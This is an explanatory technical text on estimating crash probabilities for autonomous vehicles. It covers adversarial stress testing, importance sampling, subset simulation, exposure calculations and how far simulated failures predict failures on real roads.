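A list of several hundred error sequences is not much help to an engineer, so Warner and colleagues summarised 300 failures from stress testing. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. They then grouped the results into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Adding the eigenfailures to the simulation caused a collision in every scenario tested with this planner.

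The sideways errors followed much the same pattern in every failure, while the errors along the road varied more. Warner and colleagues infer that errors along the road have the greater effect on the outcome. The evidence could equally support the opposite conclusion, since the sideways pattern common to every failure may be the essential part. The noise model also makes errors along the road several times larger to begin with.

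The recovered patterns also reflect how the adversary behaves. The collision required a leftward error, but the adversary first added unnecessary rightward errors. Such errors lower the log-probability under noise centred on zero, which is further evidence that the search had not found the most likely crash. The analysis used only failures from stress testing, so it cannot reveal any that mode collapse had excluded.

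### What the failure rates measure

The 94.6% figure is the success rate of an adversary trained to make the truck crash, not the probability that the truck will crash, even in this simulation. In the researchers' tuning runs, raising the adversary's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the truck's failure rate from 96% to 3%, although the truck and the noise model stayed the same.

The 3.1% from diffusion sampling isn't a crash probability either, because the diffusion model also learned to favour dangerous errors. The two figures therefore don't show that one method found a truck 30 times more dangerous than the other did.

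Both rates also depend on a noise model that nobody measured. Warner and colleagues specified Gaussian errors with standard deviations, in metres, of

σₓ = 0.02x + 1 along the road, and σᵧ = 0.00625y + 0.2 across it

where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in those directions. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and one lane over, these come to 2 metres and about 0.22 metres. The researchers treat them as a requirement that a sensor has to meet, which avoids the expense of measuring real sensor noise. Even a perfect calculation of the failure probability would therefore apply to a hypothetical sensor in one type of manoeuvre.

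### Is a sensor that meets the bound at least as safe?

Warner and colleagues argue that if a real sensor meets their requirement, its safety "should be as good or better" than in simulation. This is reasonable if the real errors, like the simulated ones, are independent from one step to the next, and if smaller errors never make the planner do worse. But many real errors persist across frames. Salay and colleagues explain that rain may cause an independent error in an oncoming car's perceived position in each frame, whereas a problem caused by the car's reflective surface recurs in every frame.

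Suppose a crash requires an average leftward error of at least 0.22 metres over 20 steps. The table compares the noise model with three sensors that meet the model's limit at every step.

| Sensor | Standard deviation at each step | Chance of a large enough average error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise model, independent errors | 0.22 m | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Twice as accurate, independent errors | 0.11 m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
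| Equally accurate, same error throughout the run | 0.22 m | 16% |
| Twice as accurate, same error throughout the run | 0.11 m | 2.3% |

If errors are independent from one moment to the next, the better sensor is far safer, as the researchers expect. But if the error persists, a sensor twice as accurate as required produces the dangerous average error almost 6,000 times as often as the noise model does. This can happen because a limit on the size of errors at each moment does not limit how long they last.

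In the lunar lander simulation, the main failures came from noise that happened to resemble a constant offset in measured position and tilt. Independent noise rarely does that, which helps explain why the lander failed less than once in a million runs. But a badly calibrated sensor could produce the same offset on every landing.

Navigation engineers have met this problem before. In *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure*, García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel (2020) explain that the usual form of overbounding works for a position calculated from a single moment's measurements but can fail when software combines measurements over time. For errors whose correlation fades exponentially, they derive a bound that also accounts for persistence. If the correlation time is between τ_min and τ_max, the engineer assumes a time of √(τ_min τ_max) and multiplies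 the variance by √(τ_max/τ_min). For a range of 10 to 100 seconds, the assumed correlation time is about 32 seconds and the standard deviation becomes 1.8 times as large.

Their proof covers linear estimators, and a truck's planner is not linear, so this bound alone would not be enough to support the safety claim. But engineers could use it to build a better disturbance model and repeat the searches. The adversary would then choose how much a drifting error changes at each step, instead of drawing a new error each time. The model would also need to include missed vehicles, phantom vehicles and delays, because a limit on position error does not cover a vehicle that is missing from the list.

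## Estimating the probability of failure

Warner and colleagues searched for crashes caused by a truck's planner and found some, but their searches did not measure how likely those crashes are. The failure probability, μ, is the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in a crash. Engineers can estimate μ by simulating very many such runs. They can also draw runs from a distribution that makes crashes more common, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two distributions.

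### Plain sampling

Plain sampling, or Monte Carlo sampling, means drawing N runs from the disturbance model and dividing the number of failures by N. The expected number of failures is Nμ, and its random variation is about √(Nμ), so the relative error of the estimate is about

1/√(Nμ)

Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 1% takes 10 billion runs, enough to produce 10,000 failures. At one second per run, a single processor would need more than 300 years. Few safety decisions need that much precision, but even estimating the probability to within 10% takes 100 million runs.

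### Importance sampling

As before, p(x) is the probability of a disturbance sequence x under the disturbance model. Let q(x) be its probability under a distribution that makes failures common, which statisticians call the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability unchanged:

μ = Σ p(x) × 1(x fails) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × 1(x fails)

Here 1(x fails) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The second sum is an average over runs drawn from q, so an engineer can estimate it from N such runs:

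estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × 1(xᵢ fails), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

If the proposal distribution q makes a failing run 1,000 times more likely than it is under the real driving distribution p, that run counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

Take the earlier example in which six missed frames in a row cause a crash, with a probability of 10⁻¹² if the camera misses 1% of frames independently. Suppose the run has 100 frames, and only misses in six particular frames matter. The engineer raises the miss rate to 50% in those six and leaves the others alone. One run in 64 now crashes, and each crash has a weight of

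(0.01/0.5)⁶ = 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹

About 100 of 6,400 runs will end in a crash, so the estimate will be 100 × 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹ / 6,400 = 10⁻¹², with an error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need 10¹⁴ runs to get an error that small.

The ideal proposal is the distribution of failures, p(x | failure). Every run would then fail and have weight μ, so a single run would give the right answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without knowing μ, but the closer a proposal is to it, the fewer runs the estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that under fairly general conditions the number of runs needed is about e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the proposal is from the distribution of failures. The table applies their rule to the example.

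| Proposal | Share of runs that crash | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10⁻¹² | about 10¹² |
| 50% miss rate in the six critical frames | 1 in 64 | about 64 |
| 50% miss rate in all 100 frames | 1 in 64 | about 10²⁸ |

The last two proposals produce crashes equally often, but the last one is far worse than plain sampling. Its typical run has 47 unnecessary misses in the other 94 frames. Such runs almost never happen under the disturbance model, so their weights are close to zero. Nearly all of the true crash probability comes from runs with at most three unnecessary misses, which this proposal hardly ever produces.

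*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule of thumb with an exact condition. As failures become rarer, the relative error of the estimate shrinks to zero if and only if the number of samples, N, becomes much larger than p(x | failure)/q(x) for nearly every failure x drawn from the true distribution. A proposal q that covers only some of the likely failures does not meet this condition, even if it produces many crashes.

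### The cross-entropy method

Engineers usually don't know in advance which frames matter. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal in stages, starting from the ordinary distribution:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal and rank them by a safety measure, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the least safe runs fall below, such as the bottom 1%. If that threshold is already past the point of failure, use the point of failure instead.
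3. Adjust the proposal to make the runs below the threshold more likely, counting each run by its weight p/q.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the threshold reaches failure.
5. Draw a final batch and calculate the weighted estimate.

The moving threshold solves the problem that the first batch probably contains no failures to learn from.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used this method to test two complete driving systems on a simulated 2 km stretch of a California motorway. One relied mainly on lidar, and the other also used rendered camera images. The simulation varied the starting positions and speeds of the tested car and five others, along with 404 numbers that controlled how those five drove. The team learned the range of driving behaviour from recordings of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous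 if the time to collision fell below a threshold, such as 0.14 seconds.

The proposal distributions learned by the cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling, but the saving in computation was smaller. For the lidar system, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 2.0 ± 0.9 dangerous runs per 100,000, compared with 2.0 ± 1.4 from the same number of plain runs. However, learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 plain runs would have reduced the standard error to about 0.6. The camera system needed only 20,000 training runs, and there the method was more efficient than plain sampling even with training included. None of the random variables represented a sensor fault, so the results are evidence more about dangerous traffic than about degraded perception.

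### A braking test with perception errors

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, applied the same approach to perception errors. In their CARLA simulation, one car follows another at 70 km/h, starting 15 metres behind, and the front car stops abruptly. The rear car makes an emergency stop if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. A gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash. Each run has 100 steps of 0.05 seconds.

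The detector is YOLO, a widely used neural network for finding objects in images, trained on KITTI, a public dataset of real street scenes. Innes and Ramamoorthy used a perception error model instead of running YOLO on CARLA's images. The model, fitted to YOLO's results on KITTI, determines at each step whether the car detects the vehicle ahead, based on that vehicle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden.

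Their proposal was a small neural network that set the chance of detection based on the distance between the cars. They trained it in ten stages of 100 runs each, then estimated the probability of failure from another 100 runs. They compared it with plain sampling and with a naive proposal that gave the car a 50% chance of detection at every step. The table shows averages over ten repetitions.

| Method | Runs that crashed | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
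|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | – |
| Naive proposal, 100 runs | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive proposal, 1,000 runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Simulations using the naive proposal crashed most often and gave by far the worst estimate. Like the proposal that raised the miss rate in all 100 frames, the naive proposal added misses when they made no difference, so its crashes had tiny weights. On average, these crashes were about 10⁶⁹ times less likely under the error model than the adaptive proposal's crashes. The adaptive proposal kept detection at its normal rate of 98% to 99.9% while the cars were far apart, and lowered it only as they got close enough for a miss to matter.

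The standard errors were misleading. With 100 runs, the naive proposal's standard error was 18% of its estimate and the adaptive proposal's was 76%, yet the naive estimate was too low by a factor of about 10³³. Using ten times as many runs revealed the problem more clearly, because the naive estimate rose 18,000-fold, which would not have happened if it had already settled near the true value.

Nobody can check the adaptive estimate by plain sampling, since it would take about 200 trillion runs to expect one crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy repeated the process with two other safety measures and got 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. The order of magnitude is therefore plausible for this error model, although all three estimates use the same type of proposal and could miss the same failures.

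Innes and Ramamoorthy's estimated crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ depends on an error model that may not describe a real car. They calculate the probability of a run by multiplying the probabilities of its frames, which assumes that errors in different frames are independent given the model's inputs. They acknowledge that those inputs don't include weather or light. If glare blinded the detector throughout one run in a million, the crash probability would be about 10⁻⁶, or 200 million times their estimate. The calculation demonstrates the sampling method well, but its result is not a believable crash rate for a camera-based system.

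### Subset simulation and the openpilot study

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, doesn't need a formula for the proposal. It breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. Let f be a safety measure that falls as a run becomes more dangerous, and let L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K be thresholds, the last of which is failure. Then

μ = P(f < L₁) × P(f < L₂ | f < L₁) × … × P(f < L_K | f < L_(K−1))

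Six factors of one in ten multiply to give a failure probability of one in a million. To estimate them, the engineer draws 1,000 runs and sets the first threshold so that the 100 least safe fall below it. The software copies those 100 until there are 1,000 again, then makes small random changes to the copies using a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It accepts a change only if the run stays below the threshold, and accepts unlikely changes less often, so that the runs keep their correct proportions under the disturbance model. The engineer then sets the next threshold and repeats these steps.

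If the runs at each level were independent, 6,000 runs would give a relative error of about 23%, and plain sampling would need 18.5 million runs to reach the same error. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the error is larger.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) used subset simulation to test openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the US company Comma AI. They ran it in CARLA on a motorway with five other vehicles, varying the weather and the traffic's behaviour. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, which includes crashes and extremely near misses.

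About one run in 10,000 failed. Each run lasted ten seconds at roughly 20 metres per second, so this is about one failure per 2,000 km (1,250 miles). For the rarest failures, estimates from subset simulation had up to ten times less variance than those from plain sampling with the same number of runs, but plain sampling was more efficient for events more common than one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network on the failures found by subset simulation and used it as the proposal for importance sampling. The variance was about 100 times lower than with plain sampling, even when plain sampling was given as many runs as both steps combined.

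The failures fell into four groups, one for each combination of sun or rain with low or high relative speed. In one heavy-rain crash, openpilot misjudged the lane boundaries. In a crash in direct sunlight, the perception system appropriately assigned a large uncertainty to the position of the car ahead, but the planner used that uncertainty poorly. It relied on the average estimated position, which had shifted well forward, and accelerated into the car. Separate tests of perception and planning could easily have missed this problem. A perception error model would reproduce it only if the model also supplied the uncertainty that the real system reports to its planner.

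The figure of 1,250 miles is not a crash rate for openpilot's users. CARLA had no radar model at the time, although most cars with openpilot used radar to help detect vehicles. The simulation also left out the system that disengages openpilot when the driver stops paying attention. A crash rate for real roads would also depend on how often drivers meet the simulated conditions.

### When the proposal misses a way to fail

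An estimate can look precise and still be far too low if the proposal misses one of the ways a car can fail. Suppose a car's sideways position error follows a bell curve, and the car crashes if the error exceeds four standard deviations in either direction, into oncoming traffic on the left or parked cars on the right. The true crash probability is then 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

An engineer finds only the crashes on the left and centres the proposal there. With 10,000 runs, the estimate is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with an apparent error of 2%. The true error is 50%, because the estimate leaves out every crash on the right. Those crashes are eight standard deviations from the centre of the proposal, so one would appear about once in 10¹⁵ runs. If one did appear, its weight would be at least 26 billion, and the estimated probability would jump far above 1. The method is still right on average, but only because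 the average includes these extremely rare runs.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this result. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the apparent error is very likely to stay modest. In a test with two failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single bell-curve proposal gave estimates about 50% too low, usually with an apparent error below 5%. Subset simulation gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. It can stop sampling a region early if most of the runs below the first few thresholds come from elsewhere. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports the same problem in a test with three regions, where a standard proposal missed the third.

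The motorway results may contain a milder case. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated 108 ± 10 dangerous runs per 100,000 with the cross-entropy method and 133 ± 3 from 1.3 million plain runs. The difference of about 2.5 standard errors could be chance, or the proposal, which the team had trained for a rarer event, could have neglected some types of danger. Comparing the two methods on a fairly common event is a useful check, but a proposal can pass it and still miss failures that matter only at stricter thresholds.

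Chatterjee and Diaconis show that a small estimated variance is not a reliable sign that importance sampling has converged. They suggest sampling until the largest single weight is a small share of the total, such as 1%. This check would probably have exposed the problem with the naive braking proposal, whose estimate depended on a few runs with large weights. It would not have helped in the two-sided example. The largest weight among the crashes there is only about 0.1% of the total, and no statistic calculated from the runs can reveal a region that none of them reached.

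### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a mixture proposal, which draws some runs around each known type of failure. In the two-sided example, half the runs would centre on the left and half on the right. Arief and colleagues prove that mixtures are efficient if they include every "dominating point", roughly the most likely failure in each region. The engineer still has to find those points, and each added point leaves fewer runs for the others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* recommends heavy-tailed proposals, which produce extreme values more often. These improve the chance of finding an unknown region, but more runs fall far from the failures already found.

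Arief and colleagues also offer a guarantee, which they call an efficiency certificate. It is a proof that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of log(1/μ), whereas with plain sampling it grows as 1/μ. Their method provides a weaker version of the certificate, for an upper bound on μ:

1. Simulate a first batch of runs and label each one safe or failed.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two, then enlarge its failure region until it includes every disturbance that is not milder, in all respects, than some safe run.
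3. Find the dominating points of the enlarged region and estimate its probability with a mixture proposal.

The enlarged region contains all the real failures, so its probability is at least μ. In a test with a simple car-following model, checking whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸ took about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds. Arief and colleagues estimate that plain sampling would take 3.7 months. One drawback is that the bound may be much higher than the true probability.

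The guarantee also assumes that making a failing disturbance more extreme never makes the run safe. Real driving software is often less consistent than this. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a difficult traffic test and then fail an easier one. Perception errors can break the assumption too. Sadeghi and colleagues found finely timed errors that led to a crash, but a small random change usually prevented it.

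Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that needs no such assumption. They draw a share α of the runs from a dangerous proposal and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β,

μ ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

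where V is the sample variance of the weighted results. This holds for any number of runs, even if the dangerous proposal misses an entire failure region.

Because of the last term, the bound requires many runs when failures are very rare. With 95% confidence and half the runs from each distribution, it is about 17/N even if no run fails, compared with 3/N for plain sampling. Showing that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁸ would therefore take 1.7 billion runs with the new bound and 300 million with plain sampling. A tighter formula could not remove the problem entirely, because the N/2 ordinary runs have a 5% chance of all missing a hidden failure region with a probability of 6/N. Ruling out very rare failures with far fewer runs than plain sampling requires some assumption about where they can occur.

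The bound is more useful for failures that are common enough to observe. Dietrich and colleagues tested it at failure rates near 1%. For a simulated drone with a true rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling.

### Why many random variables make estimation harder

A five-second run at 20 frames a second, with two position errors for each of five vehicles, contains 1,000 random values. Importance sampling multiplies together one weight per value, so small mismatches compound. If the proposal's centre were off by only 0.2 standard deviations in each value, the estimate would need about e²⁰, or 500 million, runs by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule.

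*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents an algorithm that learns one rule for choosing each disturbance from the current state, much as Innes and Ramamoorthy's proposal uses the distance between the cars. This makes the problem easier because the algorithm has to learn a distribution for a single step instead of the whole run. On four test systems, it gave more accurate estimates than the methods it was compared with. However, the importance weights are still multiplied over every step, so a poor rule harms the estimate more in longer runs.

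Subset simulation avoids these weights but also has trouble with many variables. When a near-crash depends on hundreds of values, a large random change to a copy of the run usually makes it safe, so the software rejects the copy. A small change leaves the copy almost identical to the original. After several levels, most of the runs may be slightly changed copies of a few early ones and fail in similar ways. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at each level can make the final estimate substantially wrong.

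In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers to 21 practitioners at a long-established car company. The practitioners said their company already used techniques like subset simulation and MCMC, but that high-dimensional scenario spaces were a key limitation. They said even simple scenarios need many parameters, and questioned which ones the published studies had included.

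An engineer can reduce the number of variables by describing a whole episode of degradation at once. For example, they could represent a spell of glare by its start, its length and the miss rate while it lasts, which takes three values instead of a separate draw for every frame. This also captures the persistence of errors across frames, which a model with independent frame errors leaves out. But the estimate then covers only failures of that form, so it would omit a crash caused by a flicker in detection at the wrong moment.

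## Whether simulated failures predict failures on the road

A simulation can estimate how often a car crashes in severe glare, but not how often the car will meet severe glare. A crash rate for real roads needs both figures, for every condition:

crashes per mile = Σ (encounters with the condition per mile) × P(crash | encounter)

The number of encounters per mile is the exposure, which has to come from records of the real world. Say a car meets severe glare once every 10,000 miles and crashes in one simulated encounter in 1,000. Glare then causes

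10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ crashes per mile

or 10 per 100 million miles. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes of all kinds over the same distance, by Kalra and Paddock's figures.

An error in either factor carries straight through to the result, and a condition missing from the list contributes zero.

| Mistake in the calculation | Estimated crashes per 100 million miles | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|
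| None | 10 | 10 |
| Glare is ten times as common as assumed | 10 | 100 |
| A crash in glare is ten times as likely as simulated | 10 | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 1,000 |
| Nobody listed glare | 0 | 10 |

Extra simulation runs reduce only the random error in the estimated crash probability. They can't correct a wrong estimate of how often the situation occurs on the road, or a simulator that makes glare too mild.

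The two factors must also refer to the same event. If the engineers simulated a car approaching a stopped vehicle in glare, their figure of one in 1,000 applies only to glare encounters with a stopped vehicle ahead. If one glare encounter in 50 includes a stopped vehicle, there would be 0.2 such crashes per 100 million miles rather than 10.

### Where exposure figures come from

Weather stations have measured visibility for decades, so their records include fog that occurs in a city once in ten years. But a station at an airport can miss fog that forms over a river crossing. Engineers can calculate the sun's position exactly, but to predict glare they also need the direction of each road, the cloud cover and the buildings that block the sun.

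Fleet logs record conditions where the cars drive, but they also depend on when the operator chooses to run the cars. Waymo, for example, has paused service during storms. Logs with such gaps understate how much heavy rain a fleet will encounter if it keeps driving through storms.

Manufacturers can estimate how often hardware faults occur from tests and repair records, but exposure, the share of driving time a car spends with a fault, also depends on how long each fault lasts. Suppose a camera fault begins once in a million hours of driving. If it freezes the image for one second, the car spends about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its driving time with the fault. If it shifts the camera slightly and nobody notices for ten hours of driving, the share is 10⁻⁵, which is 36,000 times as large.

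Conditions can also occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If 1% of drives are in fog and 10% are in low sun, multiplying the two gives 0.1% of drives with both. But fog often forms around dawn, when the sun is low. If half of the foggy drives are in low sun, the share is 0.5%. This matters because the detectors that Vassilev and colleagues tested disagreed most in fog with low sun.

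### From missed vehicles to collisions

The collision formula from Oboril and colleagues, introduced earlier, is a version of the exposure equation. For each of three speed ranges, they calculated the chance that failing to detect a vehicle on a German motorway is dangerous.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in which a miss would be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
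| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

The weighted average is the 19.9% given earlier. The slowest traffic has the highest share, mainly because drivers there more often close in on a slower vehicle.

The researchers estimated the mean time between collisions by multiplying this average by the roughly 12 severe misses an hour that they had counted by frame. The result is 2.4 severe collisions an hour, or one every 25 minutes. German motorway drivers have a severe accident about once every 130,000 hours. The misses came from an academic lidar detector that found about 90% of objects, and the researchers expect a real car with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

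The calculation also works backwards, from a safety target to a limit on perception errors. To match human drivers, a car could have at most one severe miss every 26,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would take 78,000 hours without a severe miss, compared with 390,000 hours to confirm the accident rate directly. This is a fifth of the driving, because one severe miss in five leads to a collision in the model. Confirming the miss rate also requires an independent way to detect every miss.

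One factor was based on traffic situations involving human drivers on motorways, and the other on misses in recordings released by the US company Lyft, which the researchers used because no public motorway dataset was large enough. A self-driving car that keeps longer gaps would get into fewer dangerous situations than the human drivers did.

Multiplying averages can also underestimate the collision rate when one condition raises both the miss rate and the chance of a dangerous situation. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving, raises the miss rate 1,000-fold and raises the chance of a dangerous situation from 20% to 60%. Calculating the collision rates for fog and clear air separately, then adding them in proportion to how often each occurs, gives a total almost three times as high as multiplying the overall averages.

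### A model of hazards at intersections

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* estimates exposure from recordings of human driving on multi-lane roads with complex intersections. Its simulated car moves among eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, above or below 15 metres per second, and braking for a hazard or not. The researchers measured how often human drivers moved from each state to the others.

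In the model, the car has a small chance of overlooking a hazard it meets. When it does, it takes an average of 0.8 seconds to detect the hazard in fast driving between intersections and 2.9 seconds in slow driving at an intersection.

In the model, a car that overlooked one hazard in 1,000 had a 0.1% chance of a serious accident and a 0.12% chance of a minor one over 9,100 hours, just over a year of non-stop driving. Making perception ten times more reliable cut both chances about tenfold. Hazards missed during fast driving between intersections added most to the risk of a serious accident, so the paper recommends improving perception for that kind of driving first.

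These probabilities are surprisingly low. If the car met one hazard a minute, it would overlook about 550 in 9,100 hours. The model would imply that roughly one overlooked hazard in 250,000 leads to an accident, whereas Oboril and colleagues put the figure at one severe miss in five. The two figures measure different things, since many overlooked hazards go away on their own, but most of the gap probably comes from assumptions. In this experiment, the researchers assumed that no accident could happen until the car had detected the hazard. They also had to choose the accident rate after late detection, because such rates may be impossible to measure accurately.

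The model is therefore more useful for comparing where perception failures matter than for predicting an accident rate. The researchers similarly say that once a fleet has driven far enough to measure its accident rate precisely, counting accidents would give a more precise answer than feeding the same data into the model.

Some of the exposure data were also very sparse. Of the 56 changes of state, seven never occurred in the recordings and another four occurred between one and four times. Some changes are physically impossible and should have a rate of zero, but a change that can happen would also get a rate of zero if the recordings missed it.

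### Repeating simulated tests with a real car

The exposure equation is only as accurate as the simulated crash probability, so it matters whether simulated failures also happen on the road. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked this with a real car running Apollo. They first built a detailed 3D copy of part of a California test track. In each simulated test, the car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, paused and then walked on. The testing software varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before pausing and how long they paused.

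A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The team chose seven tests to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe tests (3 tests) | 10 | 1 |
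| Clearly safe (2 tests) | 5 | 0 |

The simulation and the track therefore agreed in 62.5% of runs for the unsafe tests and 93.3% for the safe ones. If the simulation were uninformative and the runs independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence that simulation can help engineers choose dangerous tests, at least for this manoeuvre. That saves a lot of work, because setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and around 25 runs took another half day.

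Estimating a failure rate from the simulation is much harder. If the same agreement rates held for all 1,294 tests, the share that would be unsafe in reality would be

0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067 ≈ 7.8%

or about four times the simulated figure. Five out of six real failures would come from tests that the simulation had passed. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the team deliberately chose many safe tests that were close to failure. But the five runs of clearly safe tests are too few to show how much it exaggerates, since they are compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 45%.

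Results varied widely even when Fremont and colleagues repeated the same test. In one test, the car's smallest distance to the pedestrian dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres on the track. In another, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in a near miss on the track. One likely reason for these differences is that someone had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight slope properly. The team concluded that the simulation was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

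A simulation can predict an outcome correctly but get its cause wrong. Two track runs of the same test were unsafe for different reasons. In one, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and hit it. In the other, it kept switching between giving way and going first. Of the six unsafe runs, the team attributed only the collision to a perception failure.

None of the track tests deliberately degraded the car's sensors or position estimate, so they provide little evidence on whether failures found with simulated fog or a drifting position estimate would also happen on the road. The two real drives by Vassilev and colleagues don't supply the missing evidence.

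### Moving a detector from simulated to real images

*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gap in a test of perception on its own. The team recreated 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA and gave the simulated car sensors similar to those used for nuScenes. They then trained BEVFormer, a camera-based detector, on the simulated data and compared it with a version trained on nuScenes.

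| Training data | Test data | Score for detecting vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Simulated | 0.632 |
| nuScenes | nuScenes | 0.591 |
| Simulated | nuScenes | 0.129 |

The detector trained in simulation scored about 80% lower on real images, even though the team measured the simulated vehicles as 92% similar in appearance to the real ones and the lanes as 91% similar. Images that look realistic to a person can therefore still be a poor substitute for real data.

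Yu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences in the sensor data, such as image processing, compression, resolution and frame rate. They point out that real datasets differ in these ways too. A detector trained on data from one car would often do worse on data from a car with different sensors, even if both drove through the same junction. Some of the drop may therefore have little to do with simulation, but it is unclear how much, because the paper gives no score for a detector trained on one real dataset and tested on another.

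Safety testing usually does the reverse, running a detector trained on real images in a simulator. The paper doesn't report results for this kind of test. If the detector is confused by simulated images because they are unfamiliar, it will fail in simulation where it would not fail on the road. Simulated images that are cleaner than real ones will hide failures that would happen on the road.

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) heard similar concerns from nine experts who test these systems at nine companies in six countries. They said the accuracy a simulator needs depends on its purpose, so one that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception. They described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as particularly costly or difficult to reproduce. One also warned that a neural network may behave differently after engineers compress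 it to fit the car's computer, so a test of the development version may not apply to the software in the car. The interviews can't show how large these differences between testing and driving are, and the researchers found seven of the nine experts through existing contacts.

Engineers can check predictions against events that are common enough to count. If the equation predicts 40 cases of late braking in light fog over a million miles and the fleet records 120, then the exposure estimate, the simulator or both are wrong. If the numbers match, two errors may have cancelled out, and engineers still have to assume that the simulator is as accurate in dense fog as in light fog.

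### Conditions that nobody listed

Even a perfect simulator tests only the conditions that someone includes in it. Safe Autonomy's *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019), an excerpt from a paper by Philip Koopman and two colleagues, argues that simulation removes the need to wait for a known rare event but doesn't identify which rare events matter. Simulation therefore doesn't reduce the number of road miles needed to discover them, although people can drive many of those miles in ordinary cars.

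Koopman and colleagues also describe the "pesticide paradox". If developers fix their software until it passes a set of tests, it is free only of the bugs those tests can find, and a slightly different situation may still cause a crash.

The exposure equation should therefore have one more term:

crashes per mile = (sum over listed conditions) + r

where r is the crash rate from everything missing from the list. Simulating the listed conditions provides no information about r. By the 3/n rule, showing that r is below 10 crashes per 100 million miles takes 30 million miles without a crash from an unlisted cause. For deaths, showing that r is no higher than the human death rate takes about 275 million miles, the same distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths from all causes.

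Engineers can, however, estimate how incomplete their list of causes is from how often causes recur. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If a fleet has investigated 200 failures, and 10 of them had a cause seen only once, about 5% of future failures will probably have a new cause. This works only if future driving resembles past driving, and it leaves out silent failures.

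### Can search and generative models find the missing conditions?

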